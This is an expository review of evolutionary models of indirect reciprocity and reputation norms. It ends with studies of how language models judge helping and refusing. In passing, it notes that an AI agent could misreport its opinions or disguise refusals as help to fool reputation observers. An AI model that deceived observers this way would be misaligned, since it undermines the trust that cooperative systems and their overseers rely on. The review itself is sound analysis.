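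Olof Leimar and Peter Hammerstein raised this objection in 2001. *A tale of two defectors* then added errors, so that there is always someone with a bad reputation to refuse. Without errors or defectors, discriminators would help everyone and the dilemma would never arise. *Simple Records Support Robust Indirect Reciprocity* (Clark, Fudenberg and Wolitzky, 2019) makes the same point in terms of incentives. Under image scoring, helping some partners but not others is optimal only for an agent that is indifferent between helping and refusing.

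Glynatsi and colleagues derived an exact condition for evolutionary stability under public reputations, and it leads to the same conclusion. The reputational gain from helping is the value of a good reputation multiplied by how much helping raises the chance of getting one. This gain must exceed c wherever the strategy is to help and be less than c wherever it is to refuse. Under image scoring, the gain is the same for good and bad recipients, so it can't exceed c for one and be less than c for the other. Under public simple standing, helping a good recipient raises the chance of a good reputation by 97 percentage points, but helping a bad one doesn't raise it at all. Discriminators are then evolutionarily stable once b/c exceeds 1/(ε − e), which is only 1.03.

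### Drift along the tie

All three strategies earn the same when discriminators make up a particular share of the population, whatever the mix of cooperators and defectors in the rest. With b/c = 5, that share is 21%. If it changes slightly, selection restores it as long as (1 − ε)x is greater than ey. With 1% errors, this requires at least about one cooperator for every two defectors.

When all strategies earn the same payoff, selection doesn't keep defectors rare. Chance can raise their share from zero to about 53% while payoffs stay equal across strategies, although everyone's payoff falls by about 0.05 for each percentage point of cooperators that defectors replace. Beyond 53%, a slight shortage of discriminators is enough for defectors to take over.

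Discriminators can come back by chance too. Among defectors, a lone discriminator sees 99% of the others as bad and hardly ever helps, so it earns only 0.01 less than they do. In a population of 50, about 11 discriminators are enough to pass the point where the two strategies earn the same, after which selection works against defectors. This helps explain the endless cycles in Nowak and Sigmund's simulations. *Partner Choice Drives the Evolution of Cooperation via Indirect Reciprocity* describes cooperation in models of indirect reciprocity as cyclically unstable, with defection as likely as cooperation.

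A finite population with mutation can therefore show a moderate average level of cooperation under image scoring even though no cooperative state is evolutionarily stable. The average depends on how long the population spends in each part of the cycle, so an average of 50% could come from a population that cooperates fully half the time and not at all the rest of the time. How long each part lasts depends on the population's size and how often new strategies appear.

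The reputations behind these payoffs usually settle quickly at the tie. Since (ε − e)z equals c/b there, the relaxation rate is 1 − c/b. The relaxation time is therefore 1.25 reassessments at b/c = 5 but 11 at b/c = 1.1, so time-scale separation is weakest when b is only slightly larger than c. Selection is also weak near the tie, which gives reputations more time to settle. Replacing many agents at once would remove that extra time.

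### Time limits and growing knowledge

Brandt and Sigmund (2005), in *Indirect Reciprocity, Image-Scoring and Moral Hazard*, let agents' knowledge of others change over time as their social networks evolve. A stable mixture of discriminators and unconditional cooperators can then keep defectors out. Cooperation can last without discriminators taking over the population, but discriminators have to start with limited knowledge of others. A platform that shows every newcomer all other agents' complete records would not fit that assumption.

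Other exceptions depend on how long agents play. In *Evolutionary Stability of Indirect Reciprocity by Image Scoring*, Berger and Grüne (2014) include models with a fixed number of synchronised rounds among several that, in their view, rest on rather special assumptions.

A fixed number of rounds can help because the harm a refusal does to the donor depends on when it happens. Suppose everyone starts with a good reputation. Errors make bad reputations more common over time, so discriminators refuse mostly in later rounds. A refusal in the last round saves c and does the donor no harm, because nobody will consult the donor's reputation again. Defectors also refuse in the early rounds, when a bad reputation loses them more help later. This breaks the tie in favour of the two helping strategies, but only if everyone starts and stops together.

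### Judging by more than one action

Image scoring can also work if donors look further back than the recipient's last action. In *Learning to cooperate via indirect reciprocity*, Berger (2011) proposed tolerant scoring, which forgives a single refusal, and found that it can lead to stable cooperation. The analysis covered two observations per recipient, a low error rate and only three strategies: tolerant discriminators, unconditional cooperators and unconditional defectors.

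Berger and Grüne extended the model to any number of observations. Before acting, a donor sees a random sample of n of the recipient's past actions and helps if at most i of them were refusals. Intended donations fail with probability e1, but donors read the record without error. Suppose donors see only one action and tolerate no refusals. If agents have helped in a share p of past encounters, discriminators help in a share (1 − e1)p of their next ones. This share keeps shrinking until cooperation dies out.

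Discriminators that make two observations and tolerate one refusal help in (1 − e1)[1 − (1 − p)²] of encounters, and cooperation settles at (1 − 2e1)/(1 − e1). An agent that never helps gets no help, while one that already helps nearly everyone gains very little by helping more, because two refusals rarely turn up in the same sample. These diminishing returns can make discriminators better off than both agents that always help and agents that never do.

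Berger and Grüne's stability condition has an exact solution in this case. If tolerant discriminators compete only with unconditional strategies, they are stable whenever c/b lies between 2e1 − e1² and 1. Adding strict discriminators, which refuse anyone with even one refusal in the sample, lowers the upper limit to 4e1 − 4e1².

| Execution errors | Cooperation | Stable range of b/c against unconditional strategies | Stable range with strict discriminators added |
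|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99% | 1 to 50 | 25 to 50 |
| 5% | 95% | 1 to 10 | 5.3 to 10 |
| 10% | 89% | 1 to 5.3 | 2.8 to 5.3 |

Adding one obvious rival strategy removes much of the stable range. Larger samples allow more levels of tolerance, each with its own stable range. With five observations, these ranges together cover a sizable part of the possible combinations of error rate and cost-benefit ratio.

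These results depend on allowing only strategies with a fixed threshold. With b/c = 4 and 10% errors, the table shows that tolerant discriminators are stable, and they earn 2.667 if c is 1. An agent that helps in a random 86% of its encounters earns 2.669. For two observations, an agent that helps at random with some frequency earns more than the residents do, unless c/b equals 2e1 exactly. The advantage is tiny in this example and might have no effect in a small population, but learning agents that can adjust how often they help are not restricted to thresholds.

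Longer records can also create a second equilibrium. With three observations, tolerance for one refusal and a 1% error rate, Berger and Grüne's equation has a tipping point at 51% cooperation. A population that starts above it reaches 99%, and one that starts below it falls to zero. Berger and Grüne avoid this collapse by assuming that discriminators treat newcomers as though they had always helped.

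Finer scores help norms that consider the recipient's reputation as well. In *Quantitative assessment can stabilize indirect reciprocity under imperfect information*, followers of the leading eight keep a private score from −5 to 5 for every other agent. A good verdict adds one, a bad verdict subtracts one, and agents with a score of at least zero count as good. In simulations with 50 agents, a benefit-to-cost ratio of 5 and 5% observation errors, L1, L2 and L7 were each in use more than 80% of the time and produced cooperation rates of almost 90%. With two-valued reputations, L1 and L7 were in use at most 30% of the time.

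Even with this remedy, L3 to L6 failed for the same reason as with two-valued reputations. Unconditional cooperators also remained about as successful as followers of each norm, so they could still spread by chance. Cooperation lasted under L1, L2 and L7 mainly because their followers could displace defectors more easily than before. These results don't show that image scoring itself can keep cooperation stable, because under the study's norms a donor's reputation depends on whom they help.

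### Forgiving at random

Generous scoring keeps the two-valued reputation and the single observation but sometimes gives a good reputation to a donor that refused. Schmid, Chatterjee and colleagues, in *A unified framework of direct and indirect reciprocity* (2021), derived the required probability of forgiveness. In a large population where execution errors also occur, it is

1 − c / [b(ε − e)].

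This is 79% for b/c = 5 and 1% errors, exactly the share of agents that are not discriminators at the tie under plain image scoring. The two figures match because the expected loss from refusing equals c in both cases. Under plain image scoring, an agent that refuses loses its good reputation almost every time, but only 21% of the population acts on reputations. Under generous scoring, everyone acts on reputations, but an agent that refuses loses its good reputation only about a fifth of the time.

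The resulting population cooperates far more than one of ordinary discriminators. With public reputations, 98.5% of agents look good, compared with 34% under plain image scoring. The relaxation rate is again 1 − c/b, so reputations settle in a few reassessments at b/c = 5. The population can also keep cooperating when observation errors are common. If it is large and b/c = 5, the required probability of forgiveness stays above zero until observers misread 40% of actions.

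Schmid and colleagues proved that no agent can gain by deviating from generous scoring, whatever information it uses. But generous scoring is an equalizer, so no agent loses by deviating either, and the norm is not evolutionarily stable. With c = 1 and b = 5, residents, unconditional cooperators and unconditional defectors all earn 3.90. These payoffs are equal only if the probability of forgiveness matches the actual costs, benefits and errors. A defector earns more than the residents if observers forgive more often than the formula requires, and an unconditional cooperator earns more than the residents if they forgive less often.

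Agents don't have to calculate that probability. Schmid and colleagues simulated populations of 50 that could adopt any strategy based on a co-player's last action, and strategies close to generous scoring emerged through imitation and random experimentation. But cooperation through reputation declined quickly once more than one agent per generation tried a random strategy. Generous scoring works best when most agents already use it, and frequent experimentation prevents that majority from forming. Strategies based on direct experience were much less sensitive to experimentation.

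### Counting refusals in a different game

Clark and colleagues found a strict equilibrium that depends only on agents' own past actions, but they had to use a different game from the donation game. In it, two agents choose at the same time whether to cooperate. Mutual cooperation gives each a payoff of 1, and mutual defection gives 0. An agent gains an extra g by defecting against a cooperator and loses l by cooperating with a defector (this g is not the share of good reputations).

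An agent's record counts its defections and never improves. Cooperation leaves the record unchanged unless an error adds a defection. An agent is good as long as its record is below a threshold K, and two agents cooperate only if both are good. This can be a strict equilibrium, in which every deviation costs something, only if

g < l / (1 + l).

The condition means that cooperating with a defector must reduce an agent's payoff substantially more than cooperating with a cooperator. An agent whose next recorded defection would make it bad then has a reason to discriminate, because preserving its record can be worth giving up g with a good partner but not l with a bad one. In a donation game where two agents each decide whether to donate to the other, g and l both equal c/(b − c). At b/c = 5 they are 0.25, but the condition requires g to be below l/(1 + l), which is 0.2. No other ratio works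 either, since g equals l and l/(1 + l) is always less than l. The discriminator's dilemma therefore returns in the donation game, because helping reduces an agent's payoff by the same amount whoever the recipient is.

Joint work can have the required payoffs if one partner's effort is largely wasted when the other contributes nothing. Clark and colleagues give the example of animals mobbing a predator, which is much less risky when others join in.

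Even then, not everyone can cooperate. Suppose errors are very rare, agents live long and a share m of the population is good. An agent on its last chance could cooperate with everyone and keep its good record, earning m − (1 − m)l per encounter, while a bad agent earns nothing. The agent would stop discriminating against bad partners if that amount were positive, so m cannot exceed l/(1 + l). With g = 0.5 and l = 2.5, at most 71% of the population can cooperate in this limit.

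The threshold also affects whether records converge to a single steady state. In an example with 2% errors and an 80% chance of surviving each round, Clark and colleagues find one steady state if a single recorded defection makes an agent bad. If it takes two, they find three steady states, and populations that start with good records end up cooperating more than those that start with poor ones.

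### Neighbours and strangers

*A model of local and global reciprocity* (Kawakatsu, Murase and colleagues, 2026) keeps image scoring and the donation game but adds repeated contact. Each agent belongs to a small neighbourhood and plays tit-for-tat there, copying the other agent's most recent action towards anyone in the neighbourhood. It treats strangers as a discriminator would, using their public reputations. Observers apply image scoring to its actions towards both neighbours and strangers.

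In neighbourhoods of two, if b/c exceeds 1/(ε − e), there is a mix of local games and games with strangers at which neither unconditional cooperators nor unconditional defectors can invade. The same threshold applies to discriminators under public simple standing. With b = 3, c = 1 and both errors at 10%, the published equations imply that the mix works when between about 42% and 54% of games are local.

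Unconditional defectors set the upper limit on the share of games played with neighbours. A defector's neighbour soon stops helping it, so both earn nothing locally, and which of them does better depends on games with strangers. If those make up too small a share, the neighbour gains less from a good reputation than it gives up to earn one. Unconditional cooperators set the lower limit. A cooperator's neighbour receives help and usually returns it, which gives the neighbour a better reputation among strangers. The neighbour still refuses to help most strangers, since their reputations are poor, and so keeps what the cooperator gives up by helping them.

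This population resists invaders, but in the 42% to 54% range its agents help in only 6% to 9% of encounters. When one donation fails between neighbours who both play tit-for-tat, they start refusing each other, and they continue indefinitely because agents never help by mistake. These refusals also ruin the neighbours' reputations among strangers.

A more forgiving strategy does much better. It refuses a neighbour only if the neighbour's last local action was a refusal and its public reputation is also bad. With both error rates at 1.25% and 60% of games played locally, the published equations give 95% cooperation, and neither unconditional strategy can invade. When errors are frequent, this leniency can let invaders into neighbourhoods of two, but Kawakatsu and colleagues find that neighbourhoods of three prevent this. For the original strategy, however, larger neighbourhoods make the dilemma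 harder to solve.

The result also depends on whom agents imitate. Kawakatsu and colleagues compare a newcomer only with its neighbours, because agents in their model copy nobody else. In the example with 10% errors and half of all games played locally, a lone unconditional cooperator earns 1.42 and its neighbour 1.52, so the neighbour has no reason to switch. Agents in other neighbourhoods earn 0.14. If those agents could see the cooperator's earnings, or if developers compared earnings across the whole system, unconditional cooperation would spread. The forgiving strategy narrows the gap in the example with 1.25% errors, where the cooperator earns 1.90 and its neighbour 1.93, but the cooperator still earns more than agents elsewhere.

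## Ways in which private opinions come to agree

Under any norm that depends on the recipient's reputation, a refusal looks justified only to observers who share the donor's opinion of that recipient. Murase and Hilbe showed that two numbers determine whether discriminators can resist agents that act differently. One is the share of opinions that are good, and the other is the chance that an agent approves of someone another agent approves of. If the two are equal, opinions are independent and no cooperative norm is evolutionarily stable. Agents can raise the second number by talking to one another, watching the same events or making the same mistakes. They can also judge in ways that make disagreements rarer or less harmful.

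Three of the main studies use a benefit-to-cost ratio of 5 and set both error rates to 2%. The calculations below use these values unless otherwise noted.

### Gossip

*A mechanistic model of gossip, reputations, and cooperation* (Kawakatsu, Kessinger and Plotkin, 2023) describes agents that alternate between observing donations and gossiping. Each agent first judges every other agent by one donation. In each round of gossip, it then picks a random peer for each agent it has judged and adopts that peer's opinion of that agent. After a number of rounds, the agents observe new donations, and the cycle repeats until reputations settle.

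In each round of gossip, every agent adopts the opinion of a randomly chosen peer. In a population of N agents, two agents pick the same peer with probability 1/N and then agree. Otherwise they copy two different peers, who are as likely to disagree as any two agents were before the round. Each round therefore removes about 1/N of the remaining disagreement on average. After T rounds, the share left is about e^(−τ), where τ = T/N is the duration of gossip. Suppose 70 of 100 agents approve of agent A. Two random agents then disagree about A with probability 42%, which falls to 28% after 40 rounds and 15% after 100. Good and bad opinions spread equally well, so on average 70% still approve of A, and gossip doesn't make opinions more accurate.

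Agreement improves reputations later, when observers judge new donations and find fewer refusals unjustified. Under stern judging, discriminators without gossip approve of only half of one another and cannot resist defectors. Kawakatsu and colleagues derive the minimum duration of gossip that makes discriminators stable, which is 0.12 here, or 12 rounds among 100 agents. At that minimum, discriminators still approve of only 56% of one another, and reaching 90% takes 100 rounds. They considered only unconditional cooperators and defectors as rivals, but Murase and Hilbe later showed that the same minimum keeps discriminators stable against agents with any rule for choosing whom to help.

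Simple standing needs more gossip, because its main rival is the unconditional cooperator. The same equations give a minimum of 1.5, or 150 rounds among 100 agents. A higher benefit raises this minimum but lowers the one for stern judging. But falling short of the minimum matters less for simple standing, because a mixture of its followers and unconditional cooperators keeps defectors out even without gossip, though only by a small margin.

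In each of the twelve rounds, every agent has to ask about all 99 others, which makes about 1,200 questions per agent between one set of observations and the next. With 1,000 agents, it would take 118 rounds and about 118,000 questions per agent. Consulting a single source takes far fewer questions. In a second version of the model, one randomly chosen agent serves as the source, and each of the others adopts its opinion with probability Q. Two agents both consult it with probability Q², so 1 − Q² of disagreements remain. Stern judging then becomes stable once agents consult the source about a third of the time, however large the population. The source needs no special knowledge, since its opinion is as likely to be wrong as anyone else's.

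Errors in passing on opinions add up quickly. If each retelling reverses an opinion 1% of the time, 100 rounds among 100 agents lower an approval rate from 90% to 55%. Kawakatsu and colleagues find that stern judging requires more gossip when such errors occur. Under these conditions, even unlimited gossip can't match public assessment, and cooperation needs a higher benefit.

Biased gossip can help or harm cooperation. When agents tend to report bad reputations as good, cooperation needs less gossip under all three norms in the study (stern judging, simple standing and shunning). A bias towards bad reports makes it harder for simple standing and shunning to resist defectors. Under stern judging, the effect depends on how noisy gossip is. If noise is frequent, a slight negative bias does harm but a strong one helps, and with a strong bias cooperation may need less gossip than it would without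 noise. Agents who all hear the same slander agree about whom to refuse, and refusing them earns a good reputation under stern judging. The study gives every agent the same bias, so it doesn't cover agents that praise their own side and disparage the other.

Gossip also has to spread across the whole population. In *Evolution of social norms for moral judgment* (2022), agents gossip only within separate groups, and the average reputation falls as the number of groups grows. This can destabilise stern judging and shunning, while simple standing resists defectors with any number of groups. If opinions in different groups are independent, gossip within K equal groups leaves 1 − 1/K of disagreements in place. With a benefit-to-cost ratio of 2, the value the study uses, stern judging would survive with three groups but not with four.

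### Judging from the donor's point of view

An observer can also judge a donor's action using the donor's opinion of the recipient. In Radzvilavicius, Stewart and Plotkin (2019), *Evolution of empathetic moral evaluation*, observers do this with probability E and otherwise use their own opinion. Under stern judging, an observer who uses the donor's opinion gives a good reputation to a donor that refuses to help someone it considers bad, even if the observer considers the recipient good.

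Mathematically, this has the same effect on reputations as consulting a single source, with E in place of Q². The next table gives equivalent amounts of each mechanism for discriminators under stern judging.

| Disagreements that still affect judgements | Rounds of peer gossip, 100 agents | Chance of consulting one source | Chance of taking the donor's view | Good share, discriminators | Good share, lone defector |
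|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 0% | 0% | 50% | 50% |
| 89% | 12 | 33% | 11% | 56% | 45% |
| 67% | 40 | 57% | 33% | 70% | 30% |
| 37% | 100 | 80% | 63% | 90% | 12% |
| 5% | 300 | 97% | 95% | 96% | 6% |

The mechanisms affect opinions differently. Observers who always take the donor's view still watch different donations, so any two of them disagree on 7% of agents, but these disagreements no longer make a justified refusal look unjustified.

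Taking the donor's view makes no difference under image scoring, which ignores the recipient's reputation. In simulations with 100 agents, Radzvilavicius and colleagues found that stern judging produced the most cooperation when E was high, followed by simple standing and then image scoring. As E approached zero, image scoring produced the most. Image scoring therefore has its greatest advantage over the other two norms when agents cannot take one another's opinions into account.

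The habit of taking the donor's view does not always last. When discriminators under stern judging can copy one another's E (how often they take the donor's view), the published formula gives a tipping point at 27%. E rises to 73% if it starts above this point and falls to zero if it starts below it. An E of 11% is enough to keep defectors out, so a population that starts at 20% would exclude them at first but lose this protection as E fell. Under simple standing, the habit cannot last. Once observers often take the donor's view, unconditional cooperators spread among the discriminators, which favours observers who use their own opinions. E drifts down to zero, and defectors can then take over in a finite population.

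The model assumes that observers know the donor's actual opinion of the recipient. If they had to rely on the donor's own report, a defector could claim that it considered every recipient bad and keep a good reputation under stern judging or simple standing. To prevent this among AI agents, the donor would have to commit to its opinion of a recipient before the encounter, in a form that observers could check.

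### Looking twice and forgiving once

*The evolution of private reputations in information-abundant landscapes* (Michel-Mata, Kawakatsu and colleagues, 2024) models observers who still form opinions privately but use more evidence. Each observer samples M of an agent's actions, judges each by the norm and calls the agent good if a large enough fraction pass. Under the rule "look twice, forgive once", an observer samples two actions and calls the agent good if at least one passes. This resembles Berger's tolerant scoring, but it also works with norms that depend on the recipient.

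Under stern judging, a discriminator's single action looks good about 96% of the time at equilibrium. Two independent actions both look bad only 0.18% of the time, so discriminators who look at two actions and disapprove only if both look bad approve of 99.8% of one another. They approve of a lone defector only 4% of the time. Each observer draws its own sample, so opinions are still independent, but two observers disagree about fewer than one discriminator in 200. Michel-Mata and colleagues find that this rule resists unconditional cooperators and defectors under image scoring, simple standing, stern judging and shunning. Strict observers, who require both actions to be good, do worse than observers who look once, because they are more likely to see an isolated mistake.

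The rule also makes image scoring converge much faster. In a population of discriminators, the relaxation time is 17 observed donations when observers judge a donor on one observation. When they use two observations and forgive one bad action, a donor seldom loses its good reputation because it met a bad recipient, and the relaxation time falls to about two observed donations.

The rule of looking twice and forgiving once has some weaknesses. Under stern judging, a discriminator that looks twice earns about 0.03% more than a lone agent that always helps, and chance could outweigh that advantage in a small population. Under image scoring, agents that help at random with a probability just below one can invade a population in which everyone follows the rule. Michel-Mata and colleagues found that a mixture of forgiving and strict discriminators resisted such agents at every probability of helping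 they tested. Under stern judging, the rule also cannot spread from a few agents in a population of defectors, because some defectors look good and receive help.

An agent does not always benefit from collecting more evidence. When observers could choose how many actions to sample without penalty and always required half to be good, the population settled on sampling two rather than four or more. Observers with larger samples form more accurate opinions, but they are also more forgiving towards agents that sample fewer actions, which can then occasionally refuse to cooperate without losing their good reputation. Larger samples can also bring back the problem of multiple equilibria. With three or more observations, reputations sometimes settle at different levels depending on whether agents start with good or bad opinions of one another. Michel-Mata and colleagues found no such dependence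 with two observations.

The rule also works with a mixture of norms. When part of the population used image scoring and the rest used stern judging, populations that ended up with only discriminators still cooperated more than 97.5% of the time. This matters because agents from different developers may not judge by the same norm.

### Judging recipients by how others treat them

In most models, a donation changes only the donor's reputation. In *Indirect reciprocity with dual private assessment*, Yukari Jessica Tham and colleagues (2026) let observers with private opinions revise their view of the recipient too. Kobe University, where Tham works, describes one rule, "recipient image scoring", as particularly effective. Under this rule, observers see an agent as good after it receives help and as bad after it is refused help.

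Suppose C alone wrongly considers A bad. If B helps A while C watches, C changes its mind before the mistake does any damage. If C meets A first and refuses to help, everyone who watches comes to consider A bad. The observers end up agreeing in both cases, but in the second they are all wrong about A.

In a short calculation, two observers disagree on 7% of agents in the long run if they judge both donors and recipients, compared with 50% if they judge only donors. The calculation assumes that all agents use stern judging for donors and recipient image scoring for recipients, watch every donation and have a 2% chance of error in each judgement. A disagreement about the recipient still spreads to the donor, but each time an agent is a recipient, all observers reach the same new verdict about it unless one of them errs. Discriminators approve of 86% of one another and of only 16% of lone defectors.

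Tham and colleagues also used the supercomputer Fugaku to search more than a million combinations of norms. They found 61 that were both evolutionarily stable and highly cooperative, and all 61 revise the recipient's reputation in some way. Tham thinks this suggests that judging recipients may be a more general part of stable cooperation than researchers had recognised. The finding does not make the other mechanisms unnecessary, and the team suggests that several may have evolved together.

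Tham also warns that the same tendency could contribute to exclusion or bullying, if people treat someone badly simply because they see others doing so. Under this rule, a refused agent looks bad, which gives discriminators a reason to refuse it again, and each new refusal reinforces its bad reputation. In the calculation above, the agent can regain a good reputation by helping someone good, but an agent that mostly receives help, or that others avoid, has fewer chances to do so. Tham considers it an open empirical question whether people judge recipients this way.

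### Agents that run on the same language model

Copies of one language model might agree about others without exchanging a word. Whether they do depends on what they have in common.

Two agents' opinions of a third agree more than the third's general behaviour explains only if the two share evidence or errors. A shared norm is not enough. The standard equations for private assessment assume that everyone judges by the same norm, and opinions are still independent when agents watch different donations. Two copies of a model that know of different transactions may both approve of a helpful agent, but only because that agent behaves well towards everyone.

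Copies have shared evidence when they read the same entries in a transaction log. Shared evidence makes simple standing stable for benefit-to-cost ratios between about 1 and 2 when errors are rare, but it does not make stern judging stable. Copies have shared errors when they misread an entry in the same way. Let s be the probability that a second copy makes an error when the first has made one. If errors are independent, s is the error rate. If copies always err together, s is 1 and the outcome is the same as under public assessment.

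Stern judging cannot repair disagreements, so sharing errors only delays the loss of agreement unless every error is shared. With 2% errors and everyone reading every entry, opinions that start in full agreement become random with a relaxation time of 13 reassessments if errors are independent, and 125 if 90% of errors are shared (s = 90%).

Simple standing gains more. Its upper limit of 2 comes from isolated mistakes, which make up about half of all bad opinions when errors are independent. If errors are either common to all copies or confined to one, that share falls to (1 − s)/(2 − s). Discriminators then resist unconditional cooperators as long as

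b/c < (2 − s) / (1 − s).

The limit rises from 2 to 3 when copies share half of their errors, and to 11 when they share 90%. But when an error is shared, no copy disagrees with the mistaken verdict, so nobody helps the wrongly accused agent until it can act again. An agent that learned to make a refusal look like help would also deceive every copy at once.

Several recent measurements show that different language models make many of the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared 349 models on one set of benchmark results and 71 on another. When two models were both wrong, they often chose the same wrong answer. Two related Llama models did so 97% of the time, and a Google model and a Writer model with no publicly stated connection did so 99.87% of the time. Models agreed on errors more often when they were more accurate or shared characteristics.

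In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that failed a question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of questions correctly, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found weaker evidence of shared errors in a small exploratory test on 46 difficult science questions. All four models were wrong on six questions, and errors that GPT-4.1 shared with Claude models were often confident, but at least one of the comparisons rested on only 12 shared errors and was not statistically significant.

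None of these measurements tests reputational judgement, and most of the figures can't be used as estimates of s because they show how often two models choose the same wrong option when both are wrong. If the only verdicts are good and bad, two observers who are both wrong always agree, so that figure would be 100%. Estimating s requires knowing how often a second observer errs when the first does. The measurements also compare different models, whereas copies of one model might share more errors, or fewer if their instructions and memories differ. To estimate s, one could give many copies the same log entries, for which the correct verdicts are known, keep each copy's usual instructions and memory, and count how often their errors coincide.

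## How language models judge helping and refusing to help

An AI agent built on a language model judges others by whatever norm its training produced, unless a developer writes one into its instructions. In *How large language models judge and influence human cooperation*, Pires, Samson and colleagues (2025) tried to identify that norm in 21 models. They asked each model to judge short stories about helping, derived a norm from its answers, and calculated how much cooperation a population would sustain if everyone judged by that norm. They were concerned with people who adopt a model's opinions as their own, so the results do not apply directly to AI agents.

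### 43,200 stories

Each story names a donor and a recipient, and the model is told that it previously thought the recipient, or something the recipient did, was good or bad. The donor then helps or doesn't, and the model must judge the donor in one word, "good" or "bad". Pires and colleagues combined five phrasings, 240 ordered pairs of names, nine settings, two actions and two reputations to make 43,200 prompts. The names are typical of men and women from four regions. Some settings involve a concrete need, such as money for food, and some state that the donor loses less by helping than the recipient gains.

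A norm is written as four probabilities, each given by the share of "good" answers in one situation. In order, the situations are helping a good recipient, refusing to help a good one, helping a bad one and refusing to help a bad one. Image scoring is (1, 0, 1, 0), simple standing is (1, 0, 1, 1), shunning is (1, 0, 0, 0) and stern judging is (1, 0, 0, 1). The paper's methods section misprints stern judging as (1, 0, 0, 0), which is the vector for shunning.

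Pires and colleagues set the models' temperature, which controls how random their answers are, to zero. A probability of 50% therefore mostly means that a model approves of the donor in half of the stories and disapproves in the other half, rather than that it answers at random each time.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Phi-4 often declined to give a verdict, especially when the donor had refused to help or the story left the costs unstated. The study excludes such answers, so these two models' approval rates for refusals cover only the stories they judged. In a working reputation system, an observer that declines to judge would leave the donor's old reputation in place, much as the staying norm does after an encounter with a bad recipient, so four probabilities can't fully describe how it judges.

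### Agreement about good recipients, disagreement about bad ones

The table gives the share of stories in which selected models approved of the donor. It leaves out stories where the donor helped a good recipient. Every model approved in at least 96% of those, except Llama 3.1 8B, which approved in 85%.

| Model | Refuses a good recipient | Helps a bad recipient | Refuses a bad recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
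| Phi-3.5 Mini | 0% | 100% | 3% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0% | 96% | 14% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 3% | 100% | 31% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 15% | 100% | 62% |
| GPT-4o | 20% | 100% | 69% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 3% | 84% | 68% |
| Grok 2 | 0% | 72% | 51% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 3% | 62% | 70% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2% | 27% | 83% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0% | 46% | 1% |
| Llama 2 7B | 85% | 100% | 84% |

Nearly all the models agree about good recipients. The clear exception is Llama 2 7B, which approves of almost everyone.

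Fifteen of the 21 models approve at least 95% of the time when an agent helps a bad recipient, but their approval of refusing to help one ranges from 3% to 84%. Apart from Llama 2 7B, these models lie roughly on a line between image scoring and simple standing. Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 8B fall between image scoring and shunning. Llama 3.3 70B is the only model near stern judging, and Grok 2 and Gemini 1.5 Pro don't resemble any of the standard norms.

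Within most model families, newer or larger versions are closer to simple standing. GPT-3.5 Turbo approves of 31% of refusals to help bad recipients, and GPT-4o approves of 69%. Some of the increase reflects general leniency, since approval of refusing good recipients also rose, from 3% to 20%. But the gap between the two approval rates widened from 28 to 49 percentage points, so GPT-4o's judgments depend more on whether the recipient is good or bad. The two Claude models show the same pattern. A model's developer doesn't help much in predicting its norm. Of Meta's four Llama models, one approves of nearly everything, one is between image scoring and simple standing, one is between image scoring and shunning, and one is near stern judging.

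### Names, gender and context

On average, the models were more likely to approve of a woman who refused to help a man than of a man who refused to help a woman. Gender had little effect when donor and recipient were the same gender. The regions suggested by the names also affected the verdicts, most strongly when donor and recipient seemed to come from different regions. Differences due to gender or region reached almost 10%.

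*Widespread Gender and Pronoun Bias in Moral Judgments Across LLMs* (2026) reports that six model families similarly changed their judgements of fairness when only gender or pronouns changed. It also cites evidence that the same model can look neutral when it picks from fixed options and biased when it writes freely, or the reverse. The biases that Pires and colleagues measured with one-word answers may therefore differ in an agent that reasons in full sentences.

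Context affected the models' judgments more than names did. When a story described a concrete need and stated the costs and benefits, models were almost 40% less likely to approve of refusing a bad recipient than when the request was vague. AI agents that trade data or computing time usually handle concrete tasks with known costs. If the pattern carries over, their verdicts would be closer to image scoring than the averages in the table are.

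### From verdicts to cooperation

To predict the effect of each norm, Pires and colleagues modelled a population of 100 agents that play the donation game as unconditional cooperators, unconditional defectors or discriminators. For each of the 5,151 possible mixes of these strategies, the model solves the reputation equations, using the norm's four probabilities instead of the usual ones and zeros, and calculates what each strategy earns. At each step, an agent has a 1% chance of trying a random strategy. Otherwise, it compares itself with another agent and probably copies that agent's strategy if the other agent earns more. These steps determine the share of time the population spends in each mix. The "cooperation index" is the average donation rate across all mixes, weighted by that share.

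The method relies on time-scale separation, a common assumption that Pires and colleagues do not test. With public reputations, a benefit-to-cost ratio of 5 and both error rates at 1%, the index is about 0.96 near stern judging, 0.75 at simple standing, 0.51 at image scoring and 0.24 near shunning. Most of the models fall between 0.5 and 0.75.

Although discriminators are evolutionarily stable under both simple standing and stern judging, the results differ, probably because a lone unconditional cooperator among discriminators loses less under simple standing. If c is 1 and b is 5, it earns about 0.02 less than they do under simple standing and 0.11 less under stern judging, which also gives it a bad reputation for helping the bad. In a population of 100, chance can easily outweigh a disadvantage of 0.02, so cooperators can spread by chance. Once they are common, defectors can exploit them.

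Evolutionary stability under public reputations requires that helping good recipients leaves the helper better off and helping bad ones does not. This condition also applies to the language models' norms. With 1% errors, the published probabilities give the following ranges of b/c for stability, along with the relaxation time in a population of only discriminators.

| Norm taken from | b/c at which discriminators are stable | Relaxation time in reassessments |
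|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5 Mini | 1.03 to 1.06 | 17 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 1.03 to 1.26 | 6.2 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1.21 to 2.75 | 1.6 |
| GPT-4o | 1.28 to 3.30 | 1.4 |
| Grok 2 | 1.03 to 4.75 | 1.9 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 1.06 to 6.69 | 1.4 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | above 1.06 | 1.4 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | above 1.05 | 1.2 |
| Llama 2 7B | never | 1.2 |

At b/c = 5, discriminators are stable only if approval of helping a bad recipient exceeds approval of refusing one by less than 21 percentage points. Three of the 21 norms meet this condition (Gemini 1.5 Pro, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 3.3 70B), and Grok 2 misses it by about one point. This helps explain the high public cooperation that Pires and colleagues found under Grok 2 and Gemini 1.5 Pro, although neither follows a recognisable norm. Shunning also meets the condition, but its followers rarely help, so stability does not ensure a high level of cooperation.

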